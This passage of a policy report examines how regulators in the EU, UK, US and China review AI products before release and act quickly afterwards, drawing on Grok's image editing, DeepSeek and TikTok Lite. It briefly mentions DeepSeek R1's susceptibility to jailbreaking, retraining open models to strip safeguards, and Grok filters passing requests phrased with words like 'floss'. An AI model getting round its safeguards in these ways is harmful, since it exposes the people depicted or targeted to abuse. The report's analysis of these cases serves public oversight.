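Posner's opinion anticipated this difficulty. It describes a judge who must act in haste on an incomplete record, weighing factors that "usually cannot be quantified", and offers the formula as a way of setting out those factors, not as a new legal standard. A regulator can use the models in the same way, to identify questions it can often answer in days: whether stopping the product would end the harm, whether a small trial could reveal it, and whether users have a good substitute. For Grok's image editing, all three answers favoured quick action whatever the exact probabilities, because the images would remain after the tool was withdrawn, testers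 could have found the fault, and people had other ways to edit a photograph.

A temporary order reduces the harm from a mistake because it lasts only days or weeks. Its value depends on what the regulator learns in the meantime. A complete block prevents the regulator from learning from use, so it has to inspect or test the system, as South Korea's regulator did while DeepSeek's app was out of the app stores. Otherwise, it will know little more when the order expires.

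Partial restrictions let use and learning continue. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) studied regulators who don't know what companies know, and found that a fixed limit on scale gives the best result in the worst case. Below the limit, a company can stop when it learns bad news. At the limit, it has to stop even if it is still optimistic, which protects society from a company that always finds just enough reason to continue.

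*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extended this to a regulator that learns both from use and from the passage of time. The best policy in that model is a cap on scale at each date, which the regulator raises as evidence of safety comes in. If a company goes more slowly than the cap allows, society does at least as well, because the company may be holding back in case of bad news. The result holds even when the regulator does not know what the company knows and wants, but the regulator still needs its own estimates of risk, harm and benefit to set the cap.

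If a product with 1 million users would otherwise double every two days, such a limit could hold it to doubling every ten days. It would then have 2 million users on day 10 instead of 32 million, and by the exposure formula, exposure over the ten days would fall by 84%. Existing users would keep the product. Removing DeepSeek from Korean app stores worked roughly like a cap at the current number of users, who could keep sending it prompts. If all of the estimated 1.21 million had done so every day, they would have added about 65 million user-days of exposure in the 54 days before DeepSeek stopped passing the prompts to another firm.

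Once everyone has a feature, it is too late to cap the number of users, but a regulator can still seek a limit on what the feature does, like the one X announced for Grok on 14 January. Suppose such a limit prevents 90% of the harm and gives up 5% of the benefit. If the harm would be nine times the benefit, the probability of harm at which acting breaks even falls from 10% for a full ban to 0.6% for the limit, so a regulator could justify the limit with very rough estimates.

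## Whether review before release is realistic

The economic models favour learning about a product while few people are using it. Review before release tries to do this before the public has the product at all. Governments have used or proposed four forms of it, which differ in who does the checking and whether the company has to wait for an answer:

- **Approval**: the company can't open the product to the public until an authority agrees.
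- **Notice and waiting**: the company tells the state about the product and holds it back for a fixed time while officials examine it.
- **Self-assessment**: the company examines the risks itself and sends a report to the regulator, but does not have to wait for a reply.
- **Voluntary testing**: a government institute tests the product by agreement with the company and has no power to stop the release.

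### Approval in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued rules for AI-generated media on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's launch (Neuillé, 2025, *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*). They covered "deep synthesis", a term hardly anyone outside regulatory and academic circles used, and required providers to label synthetic content and tell users about it. Neuillé argues that ChatGPT made the rules obsolete almost at once. Their successor, the Interim Measures on generative AI, took effect on 15 August 2023.

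Under the Interim Measures, a company that offers the public a service that could sway opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithms with the regulator. *EADC* (2026), a paper on testing whether language models comply with the law, also lists content labelling, data compliance and ethical review among China's requirements. The company files documents rather than applying for a licence, but a public chatbot can't open until the regulator accepts the filing, so in practice the system works as approval. The search company Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot months before the Interim Measures took effect but opened it to the general public only afterwards.

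China is the best evidence that a large country can require approval for chatbots and still have a competitive industry, since DeepSeek developed under these rules. But the Chinese assessment also covers political content, so it is a poor guide to how long a review limited to safety would take.

Approval in one country does little to protect users elsewhere. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Whatever checks DeepSeek passed in China, it became available in South Korea without a Korean privacy policy and in Italy without an EU representative.

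### Self-assessment in the European Union

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks every year and before they deploy a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Under the second duty, the European Commission is checking whether X reported on Grok's functions before deploying them. The law sets no waiting period, so a platform that has done its assessment can launch the feature without waiting for the Commission to respond.

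X's three annual reports did not mention Grok. Vergnolle found that Grok comes in three variants, so working out which of them belong to X's service required analyzing both corporate law and the technology. The platform makes that decision first, and can leave its riskiest product out of the report by deciding it is a separate service. Vergnolle wants the Commission to use the Grok case to clearly define what counts as a related system.

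She also found that X read "protection of minors" narrowly, mostly as age checks and children's access to the platform. That reading leaves out what adults can do with photographs of children. One of the reports called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" and still concluded that X had the risk under control.

The Commission could have seen the omission in documents it already had, but it opened its investigation of Grok only after the images had spread. Sending reports to a regulator achieves little unless someone there checks them for omissions.

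It should at least be easy to prove whether X sent the Commission a report on Grok before deployment, as with DeepSeek's missing EU representative. But the duty to report applies only to features with a "critical impact", and a company can dispute whether its feature reached that threshold.

Companies are also behind on another EU reporting duty. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission could enforce this from 2 August 2026. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, a fast version of an OpenAI model, but none for Sol, the most powerful version. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention any removal of child sexual abuse material from the data. These summaries are not risk assessments, but they suggest that reporting duties are weak without enforcement.

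### Voluntary testing in the United States

The main American testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it signed agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards, which let testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Britain's AI Security Institute likewise tests models by agreement and can't block a release.

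On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that directed agencies to design, within 60 days, a framework through which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

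Officials had disagreed for weeks about how strict the programme should be. A draft in May allowed the government 90 days, while some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reports that some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines in the United States. The signed order rules that out by stating that nothing in the section on the framework authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

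Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often described them as a wait before public release. If a company then gives those partners a few weeks of early access, the public could wait well over 30 days.

### Two weeks in June 2026

Around 12 June, without waiting for the framework, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, only days after unveiling them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and Fable 5 returned within days, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

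On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to only about 20 approved organisations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. That was less than half the maximum in the order and close to the 14 days that some companies had wanted.

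Accounts differ on whether OpenAI had a choice. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cited sources who said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Sam Altman and warned him not to release the model without approval. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release. OpenAI described the limited launch as a response to the government's request and objected to making the arrangement "the long-term default".

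The account of the phone call comes from unnamed sources, but the sequence of events supports it. The Commerce Department had just forced a competitor's models off the market, so refusing the request would have been very risky for OpenAI, and the voluntary review probably worked much like a required approval.

This single review, which officials gave priority, shows that a review can take less than two weeks. An office handling a dozen models at once would probably need longer.

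### The unpublished American framework

The administration finished the framework in August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), based on sources briefed at White House meetings, gives the fullest account of it. The framework covers only closed models, meaning those a company runs on its own servers, that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly. Officials from several agencies share the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version the public will get, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix what the testers find.

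CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret in September. The administration later declined to give key documents about it to a non-profit group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking skills would help developers train their models to pass it. But the number of reviews and how long each one took could hardly help an attacker, and without those figures nobody outside the government can tell how much delay the system causes.

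CAISI, the testing body that the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has its own problems. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called the body "tiny" and said it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

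A review that depends on the White House can also serve purposes other than safety. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, concludes from the June directive that the US government can withdraw a commercial model at any time without notice. According to the paper, the French president warned that Europe could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

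### Bills that would require approval

Three proposals in the US Congress would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them in early December:

| Proposal | Before release | Who does the testing |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | An advanced model needs approval | Independent verification organisations |
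| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Models must meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models | Independent verification organisations |

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. Even companies would benefit, since a statute has to specify who decides and on what grounds, and a company could challenge a refusal in court.

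They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would have evaluators test models before a company uses them internally as well as before it sells them. But most of its measures would start only 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

In September, senators were negotiating a separate draft that would also let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign rules, warns that small disagreements over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation. Defining a covered model is one of the hardest parts of any approval system, and the White House's framework leaves the definition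 vague.

### How often Europe has had to wait

Critics of stricter rules argue that companies will release products later, or not at all, in places that have them. The best available count, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the American release, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK.

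The study includes 68 cases of delay or non-release. This total appears to count a model twice if it was late in both markets, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support, leaving three without a clear main cause.

The regulation was mostly data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. Features that handle images, audio or live video met more obstacles than text features. Britain's data protection law is similar to the EU's, and GovAI attributes the difference between Britain and the EU to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

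Data protection law does not normally require a company to get approval before a release. The delays that GovAI counted therefore mostly show what happens when companies are unsure what a law allows, and they do not measure how much delay review before release would cause. A review that gave a clear answer within a few weeks might have shortened some of those delays.

Euronews (2026) reported that companies also blame the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms. GovAI found no strong evidence that either had delayed a language model. Both accounts could be right, because the companies' complaints cover many kinds of tools and GovAI studied only language models. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had also applied for only ten months of the period, and nobody could enforce them until August 2026.

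Europeans rarely had to wait for the best model, as ranked by the Epoch Capabilities Index from results on many tests, and people in the UK never did. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked first, although developers could use it through Anthropic's programming interface from the start. Meta had the worst record, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in the UK.

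The study can't show how much Europeans lost, because it counts a model that arrived a week late the same as one that never came, and a minor update the same as a flagship. It also doesn't show whether any delay prevented harm. GovAI judged the causes from public sources, and companies have an obvious interest in publicly blaming regulators. The study leaves out xAI and DeepSeek, whose products caused two of the main cases in this report.

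The study's American baseline is another limitation, because it records no delay when a company holds a model back everywhere. The 13 days that everyone waited for GPT-5.6 would not appear in the study even if its data ran to July.

GovAI found no public model delayed or withheld in Europe from January to May 2026. This may be partly luck. At the average rate of about four releases a month, companies would release about 20 models in five months. If each had an 11% chance of being late in the EU, there would be a 10% chance that none was. That chance is probably lower in reality, because companies release models more often now than in 2018. The decline in delays also fits a longer trend, which GovAI links to clearer guidance and more experienced legal teams. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than their own regulators.

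### What a reviewer could have found

The next table sorts the faults in five earlier cases by how hard they would have been to find before launch.

| Product | Visible in a short check | Needed testing or inspection | Hard to foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | No adequate privacy notice for people whose data it used; no age check | No clear legal basis for training; false statements about real people | A million users in five days; the bug of March 2023 |
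| DeepSeek's app, January 2025 | No EU representative; no privacy policy in Italian or Korean | Prompts going to another Chinese firm | The surge two weeks after launch |
| Grok's image editing, 2025 | No check that the person in the photograph had agreed | Filters that let through requests with words like "floss" | Musk's post and the speed with which users copied one another |
| ElevenLabs' voice cloning, January 2023 | No effective check that the speaker had agreed | How convincing a cloned voice is on the phone | A fake Biden call to New Hampshire voters |
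| Sora, September 2025 | Famous characters available unless their owners objected | How closely the videos copied them | Which characters and people users would choose |

An official with a one-page checklist could have found most of the legal faults. OpenAI took 17 days to meet the Garante's first seven conditions in April 2023. If it had met them before launching ChatGPT, with a plan to add real age checks later, it would have removed the regulator's most straightforward objections.

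Testing would have been almost as quick for Grok. A tester could have uploaded an invented photograph, as the investigators of the nudification sites later did, and tried the filters in an afternoon. A fault that appears in one request out of 20 has a 95% chance of showing up within 60 requests. For a fault that appears once in 10,000 requests, the same chance takes about 30,000. Software can send that many, but somebody has to think of the right kind of request first. Testers can't lawfully try to produce sexualised images of children, so they would have to infer that risk from requests about adults.

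Some harms would escape any short review. Emotional dependence on a chatbot can take longer to develop than a 30-day test lasts. Nobody could have predicted that a political consultant would use a cloned voice to discourage voting, but a reviewer could easily have predicted fraud and impersonation in general. A consent check would have made such uses harder even if nobody foresaw the exact one.

Today's reviews would have missed almost all of this, because they examine other risks. The American framework covers national security risks in the most advanced closed models, such as the ability to write attack code, and doesn't check whether the app around a model asks for a date of birth. ChatGPT in 2022 was a chat interface built on a model family that was already available, DeepSeek published R1 openly, and the dangerous part of Grok was an editing feature. The Digital Services Act did cover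 Grok on X, but it left the checking to X.

### Frequent releases

The most common objection is that companies release models too often for anyone to review them. The 375 releases in GovAI's data average about four a month across just four companies. At that rate, if each review took 30 days, about four models would be under review at any time, and more at today's higher rate. CAISI had completed a little over 40 evaluations in total by May 2026.

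Reviewing every release in the same depth would be wasteful, though, because many are smaller or cheaper versions of a model that testers have already seen. A short checklist could cover privacy notices, age checks, consent and a contact for complaints, leaving full tests for products with a new and risky ability. The checklist would have caught many of the problems with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and full tests would have caught many of the problems with Grok.

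The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would add capacity by relying on independent verification organisations. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors could do much of the routine work, but they have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit selects and pays them, so a regulator would need to recheck some of their reports.

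Delay also hurts a company more if its competitors don't have to wait. American firms compete with one another and with increasingly capable Chinese open models (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Companies do sometimes accept long delays voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its newest model for six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The delay is more than three times as long as OpenAI's in the summer, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it could be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The example is less encouraging for consumer products, where the people at risk are strangers in photographs and a company has less reason to fear for its own reputation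 or for national security.

### New features in existing products

A review triggered only by a new model or a new company can miss a new button in an existing app. Grok's image editing could have been reviewed at three points in 2025: when the @Grok account first edited images in about April, when the model improved in July, and when the "Edit Image" button appeared in December. If a rule requires review only for significant changes, the company decides whether each change qualifies, and each can look small compared with the one before.

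A list of risky functions would work better than a general threshold. It could include editing photographs of real people, copying a voice from a recording, and companion chatbots open to children. A company adding a listed function would have to submit test results and wait, say, two weeks before release. Unlisted functions, such as a better spell-checker, would need no review. Under this rule, X would have faced a review in April 2025, about eight months before the surge.

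Lists of regulated functions go out of date, as China's deep synthesis rules and the first draft of the AI Act did when ChatGPT arrived. Letting regulators add functions without new legislation would reduce this problem, but the first product with an unexpected function would still be released without review.

### Staged release

Staged release can reveal problems that testers don't think of, because real users try things testers would not. It also limits the damage if something goes wrong.

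The figures for Grok suggest that even a small first stage of release would have been enough to reveal the problem. In the nine days before Musk's post, the @Grok account posted about 35,000 images a day. If X had allowed image editing for only 1% of its users, and they had behaved like the rest, the account would have posted about 350 a day. If 53% of those images showed people in minimal attire, as in Bouchaud's sample, there would have been about 180 such pictures on the first day, and anyone looking through the output would have noticed. The estimate could be too high, because users partly copied one another and fewer would have had examples to copy.

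The choice of first users matters as much as their number. GPT-5.6 went to about 20 organisations approved by the government, and Mythos 5 to about 100 companies and agencies. Starting with such partners is sensible if the danger is hacking, because they can use the model to repair their own systems before attackers have it. The same approach would have been useless for Grok, because banks and power companies would not have used it to undress strangers in images. A trial for a consumer product needs a random sample of ordinary users, including some who will misuse it.

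Limits on access also have to be effective, and Sora's invitation codes were not. Limiting a feature to selected accounts is harder to evade. In 2024, OpenAI took a stricter approach with a tool that copies a person's voice from a short recording. It demonstrated the tool publicly but opened it only to a small group of partners. ElevenLabs had limited access to its own voice-copying tool only after people began misusing it.

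### Models that anyone can download

Review before release matters most for openly published models, because nobody can recall them, yet governments review these models least. Axios reports that the American framework excludes them and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. According to CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, the EU's AI Act partly exempts them unless they pose a "systemic risk", in which case its full duties apply.

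The EU's voluntary code of practice asks all developers of general-purpose models to adopt core safety measures before release. Because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code's approach to them concentrates on safeguards built in beforehand, documentation, and warnings to businesses that build on them, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which covers the governance of openly published AI.

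Someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it to remove such safeguards. CEPS cites tests in which the security company Palo Alto Networks found DeepSeek's R1 highly susceptible to "jailbreaking", or wording requests to get around a model's refusals. A review before publication could have found that weakness. The reviewer would also face the harder question of what the model could do with no safeguards, because some users will have it in that form.

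A strict national review might also shift development elsewhere without making these models safer. If American or European authorities held back an open model, users could download a Chinese one of similar ability. Only the Chinese government could have made DeepSeek wait before publishing R1 in China. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that it may restrict its companies' future models, for example if someone uses one to attack Chinese interests.

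## Powers and deadlines that work within days

Any review before release will miss some faults, and no European or American authority had examined ChatGPT, DeepSeek's app or Grok's image editing before their use surged. Protection then depends on what an authority can order or persuade a company to do in the first days of a surge. The table lists the main emergency powers in the EU and Britain.

| Power | What triggers it | Who decides | How long it lasts |
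|---|---|---|---|
| Limit or ban on processing data (GDPR, Article 58) | A breach of privacy law | The competent national authority | Until the authority lifts it |
| Urgency procedure (GDPR, Article 66) | Exceptional circumstances and an urgent need to protect people's rights | Any national authority concerned, for its own territory | Three months at most |
| Court suspension (Ireland's Data Protection Act, section 134) | An urgent need to protect people's rights | The High Court, if the Irish regulator applies | As the court orders |
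| Interim measures (Digital Services Act, Article 70) | An urgent risk of serious damage to users, and an apparent breach | The European Commission | A fixed period, which the Commission can renew |
| Order to keep documents (Digital Services Act, Article 72) | Routine supervision of a very large service | The European Commission | As the order states |
| Business disruption measures (UK Online Safety Act) | A continuing breach and a risk of significant harm | A court, if Ofcom applies | As the court orders |
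| Restriction or recall of a general-purpose model (AI Act, Article 93) | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | The European Commission | No set limit |

### Emergency orders under privacy law

Regulators have issued their fastest orders by using their ordinary power to limit data processing. Italy's Garante imposed such a limit on DeepSeek two days after sending its first questions, without needing approval from a court or another authority. But the EU's one-stop shop normally prevents a regulator from using this power against a company whose main EU office is in another country, so the Garante could not simply repeat its 2023 order against ChatGPT today.

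Article 66 of the GDPR lets any national authority concerned act at once in an urgent case, without waiting for the lead authority, on its own territory and for up to three months. The authority must send its reasons to the other authorities, the European Data Protection Board and the Commission. If it wants a lasting measure, it can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board must adopt within two weeks by simple majority, according to DATUREX's *Art. 66 GDPR*.

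Authorities have had mixed results with this procedure. On 10 May 2021, Hamburg's authority banned Facebook from using the data of WhatsApp users in Germany for its own purposes, after WhatsApp changed its privacy policy, as JD Supra reported. Two months later the Board declined to order lasting measures because it found that Hamburg had shown neither a breach nor the necessary urgency. Norway's authority had more success in 2023, when it temporarily banned Meta from some kinds of personalised advertising and the Board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area in October.

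Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for many American technology companies, can apply to the High Court for an urgent suspension under section 134 of the country's Data Protection Act. On 8 August 2024 it became the first lead authority in Europe to take such action, over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed the same day to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

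The court stage was very fast, but it came 93 days after the processing began and followed what the regulator called "extensive engagement" with X. The judge, Ms Justice Reynolds, accepted that the case was urgent. She noted that X had introduced its extra safeguards months after the processing started and had not given them to all users at once. On 4 September, X made its promise permanent and the court struck out the case (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

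The settlement ended the case without a court ruling on the main legal question, which was whether the training was lawful. That day the regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on the use of personal data in AI models. It announced no requirement to delete or retrain a model, although the judge's remarks suggest that X was already training an early version of Grok on the posts. The action stopped further use of the data but probably did not remove what the model had already learned.

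### Interim measures and the TikTok Lite case

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can order interim measures only against very large platforms and search engines, and only after opening proceedings that could end in a finding that the company broke the Act. Article 70, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88) — Implementation, cooperation, penalties and enforcement*, requires only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that a breach appears to exist on the evidence so far.

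The best example of speed under the Digital Services Act is the TikTok Lite case, in which the Commission never issued the order. TikTok launched the separate app in France and Spain in April 2024. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission was concerned that the programme could be addictive, especially for children. TikTok had also not sent the risk assessment that the Act requires before such a launch.

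On 17 April, the Commission asked TikTok for the assessment within 24 hours. IRIS's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* reported that the Commission extended the deadline but TikTok missed it. On 22 April, the Commission opened proceedings and said it intended to suspend the rewards programme. It gave TikTok one more day to submit the assessment and two days to argue against the suspension. Euronews' *TikTok suspends rewards in Lite app in the wake of EU probe* (2024) reported that TikTok submitted the assessment on time.

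On 24 April, two days after the threat and a week after the first request, TikTok itself suspended the programme for an initial 60 days. The suspension applied immediately to new users and by 1 May to everyone else, and TikTok paused the app's launch in other EU countries, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). TikTok then promised to withdraw the programme permanently from the EU, and the Commission made that promise legally binding on 5 August, closing the case 105 days after opening it. TikTok also promised not to launch a substitute that would get around the withdrawal, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024).

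Several things made this case unusually easy. The Commission did not have to prove that the programme was addictive, because a missing report was enough to suggest a breach. TikTok could give up a promotional scheme in two countries without damaging its main business. The Commission had also been investigating TikTok in another case since February, so the company had good reason to avoid a second dispute.

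The Grok case began with a similar suspicion about a missing risk report, but the European Commission opened the investigation only after X had announced its main restrictions. The Commission's earlier order to keep documents only preserved evidence.

If the Commission had started the TikTok sequence against X on 31 December, the day use of Grok's image editing took off, and X had yielded as quickly as TikTok did, the restriction would have come on 7 January. X introduced its first restriction on 8 January anyway. The fastest European precedent would therefore have brought the restriction forward by only one day, which would have prevented at most about a fifth of the sexualised images from the first eleven days, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate's count.

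### Recalling a general-purpose model

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that the developer of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have used the recall power yet.

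The law sets no deadline for using this strong power. The Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting a measure, and it can ask the company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. These steps could take months. A recall would also do little about an open model that people have already downloaded.

### Why Ofcom calls the bar high

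Ofcom can't order a company to suspend a feature during an investigation. In urgent cases, a court can instead impose *business disruption measures* under the Online Safety Act, ordering payment providers or advertisers to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom says the court may grant these measures only if they are appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK. In February, Ofcom said it was unlikely to seek a block routinely because of the possible effect on freedom of expression.

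The Act allows interim orders, but they save little time. Ofcom has to show that the company is probably breaking the law and that the harm is too serious to leave until the investigation finishes. In practice this takes about as much evidence as a full order, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter that Ofcom's head of online safety sent to a House of Lords committee on 6 October.

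The case that came closest to a block concerned a suicide forum based in the United States, which campaigners have linked to more than 130 deaths in Britain. Ofcom opened an investigation in 2025 and found in May 2026 that the forum had failed to protect British users from illegal content. It fined the provider £950,000 and said it was preparing to apply for a court order. The forum had already tried to block visitors from Britain, but registered users could still log in. It then closed that gap, and most people in Britain could no longer reach the site without a VPN.

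This improvement ended Ofcom's case for a block. The Act allows a block only while a breach continues, and on 20 July Ofcom concluded that the forum had done everything British law could require. Officials had considered asking for an order that would take effect automatically if the forum reopened to British users, but the Act does not provide for one, so Ofcom would have to apply to the court after any reopening.

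The same rule would have made it difficult to block X in January. X announced its main restrictions two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, so a judge might have concluded that the breach had ended. A company can therefore avoid an order by stopping the harm just in time, which is a good result for the public only if the change lasts.

In the October letter, Griffiths suggested several changes:

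- Courts could grant an order in advance against a service that has stopped breaking the law but could easily start again.
- Ofcom could obtain an interim order if it suspected a breach and the matter was urgent, without having to show that a breach was likely.
- An unpaid fine could be enough to justify an order.
- One order could cover later copies of a site, so that Ofcom would not have to return to court for each.
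- Ofcom could itself require a company to act temporarily in an urgent case.

Only the last change would be likely to work within days. Griffiths acknowledged that a court process would not be particularly speedy, even with the other changes. If Ofcom could give such orders itself, its power would be close to the Commission's under Article 70. Ofcom has an interest in having more powers, but the forum case supports its complaint.

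### Services outside Ofcom's reach

The Online Safety Act covers search services, services that publish pornography and services on which users share content with one another, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that does none of these things. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it generally doesn't apply to an image the chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic or other users of the chatbot can see it.

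As a result, Ofcom could investigate sexualised images that the @Grok account posted on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, even if the victim was the same and the pictures looked the same. Ofcom said on 3 February that it was considering whether to investigate xAI, the app's provider, over a different duty to keep children away from pornography. On the same day, Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation into how X and xAI developed and deployed Grok. Privacy law therefore filled part of the gap, but through an ordinary investigation, which is slow.

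British law also makes it harder for a regulator to notice a missing risk assessment. A platform has to write one but need not submit it unless Ofcom formally asks, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). The Commission could act against TikTok within days because the missing report was evidence of a breach, whereas Ofcom would have to request the document and read it before it could act.

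### Pressure without an order

In most of the fast cases, the company backed down before the authority issued an order. The table shows the number of days between the authority's action and the company's response.

| Company | What the authority did | Days until the company acted |
|---|---|---|
| X, training of Grok | Applied to the Irish High Court | 0 |
| TikTok, rewards programme | Threatened to suspend the programme | 2 |
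| X, Grok's image editing | Asked for an explanation within four days (Ofcom) | 3 |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Sent formal questions, then asked it to suspend downloads | 15 |
| DeepSeek, Germany | Asked it to comply or withdraw its apps (Berlin) | It did neither in the following 52 days |

Many governments were putting pressure on X in January 2026, so the third result wasn't due to Ofcom alone. The first two suggest that a specific threat with a near deadline works well against a company with an EU office and a lot of other business in the market. DeepSeek had no office in Germany and little to lose there.

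The table probably makes this approach look more successful than it is, because the public rarely hears about requests that fail. When somebody asked Ofcom for the records of its urgent contact with X, Ofcom refused because the law forbids it to disclose what it learns about a business through such contact. Companies and regulators also tend to announce agreements, while a request that a company ignored would leave little trace.

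Companies can contest formal requests too. In February 2026, Ofcom sent Meta, TikTok and X legally binding demands for detailed data about content moderation, including how many users had seen harmful content. *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies challenged the demands in the High Court and lost on 30 October, about eight months after Ofcom sent them. These were not emergency requests, but the case shows how long a dispute over information alone can last. An informal question with a short deadline may get a faster answer, because a company has less to challenge.

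Authorities can also warn the public, which requires no cooperation from the company and no finding that it broke the law. On 3 February 2025, two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Luxembourg's privacy regulator warned that the service could store and pass on whatever users typed. The Dutch regulator warned people that day against uploading personal data, and Lithuania's urged caution on 11 February. A warning can protect people before they type anything sensitive, which an order issued weeks later can't do.

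Warnings work only if users hear them and act on them, and there is no good evidence on how many did in the DeepSeek case. They also do little for people who don't use the product, such as the women whose photographs other people gave to Grok. *DeepSeek One Year Later* calls warnings a legitimate but imperfect way for authorities to adapt when they can't enforce the law directly.

### Acting through app stores and internet providers

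If a company is out of reach, an authority can turn to the businesses that deliver its product. Berlin's data protection authority tried this with DeepSeek. On 6 May 2025, it asked the company to either withdraw its apps from German app stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June, the authority reported the app as illegal content to the Irish companies that run Apple's and Google's stores in Europe (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

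The authority used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which requires online services to let people report illegal content and to review each report promptly. Three other German authorities coordinated with Berlin, but the stores kept the app, which they were free to do.

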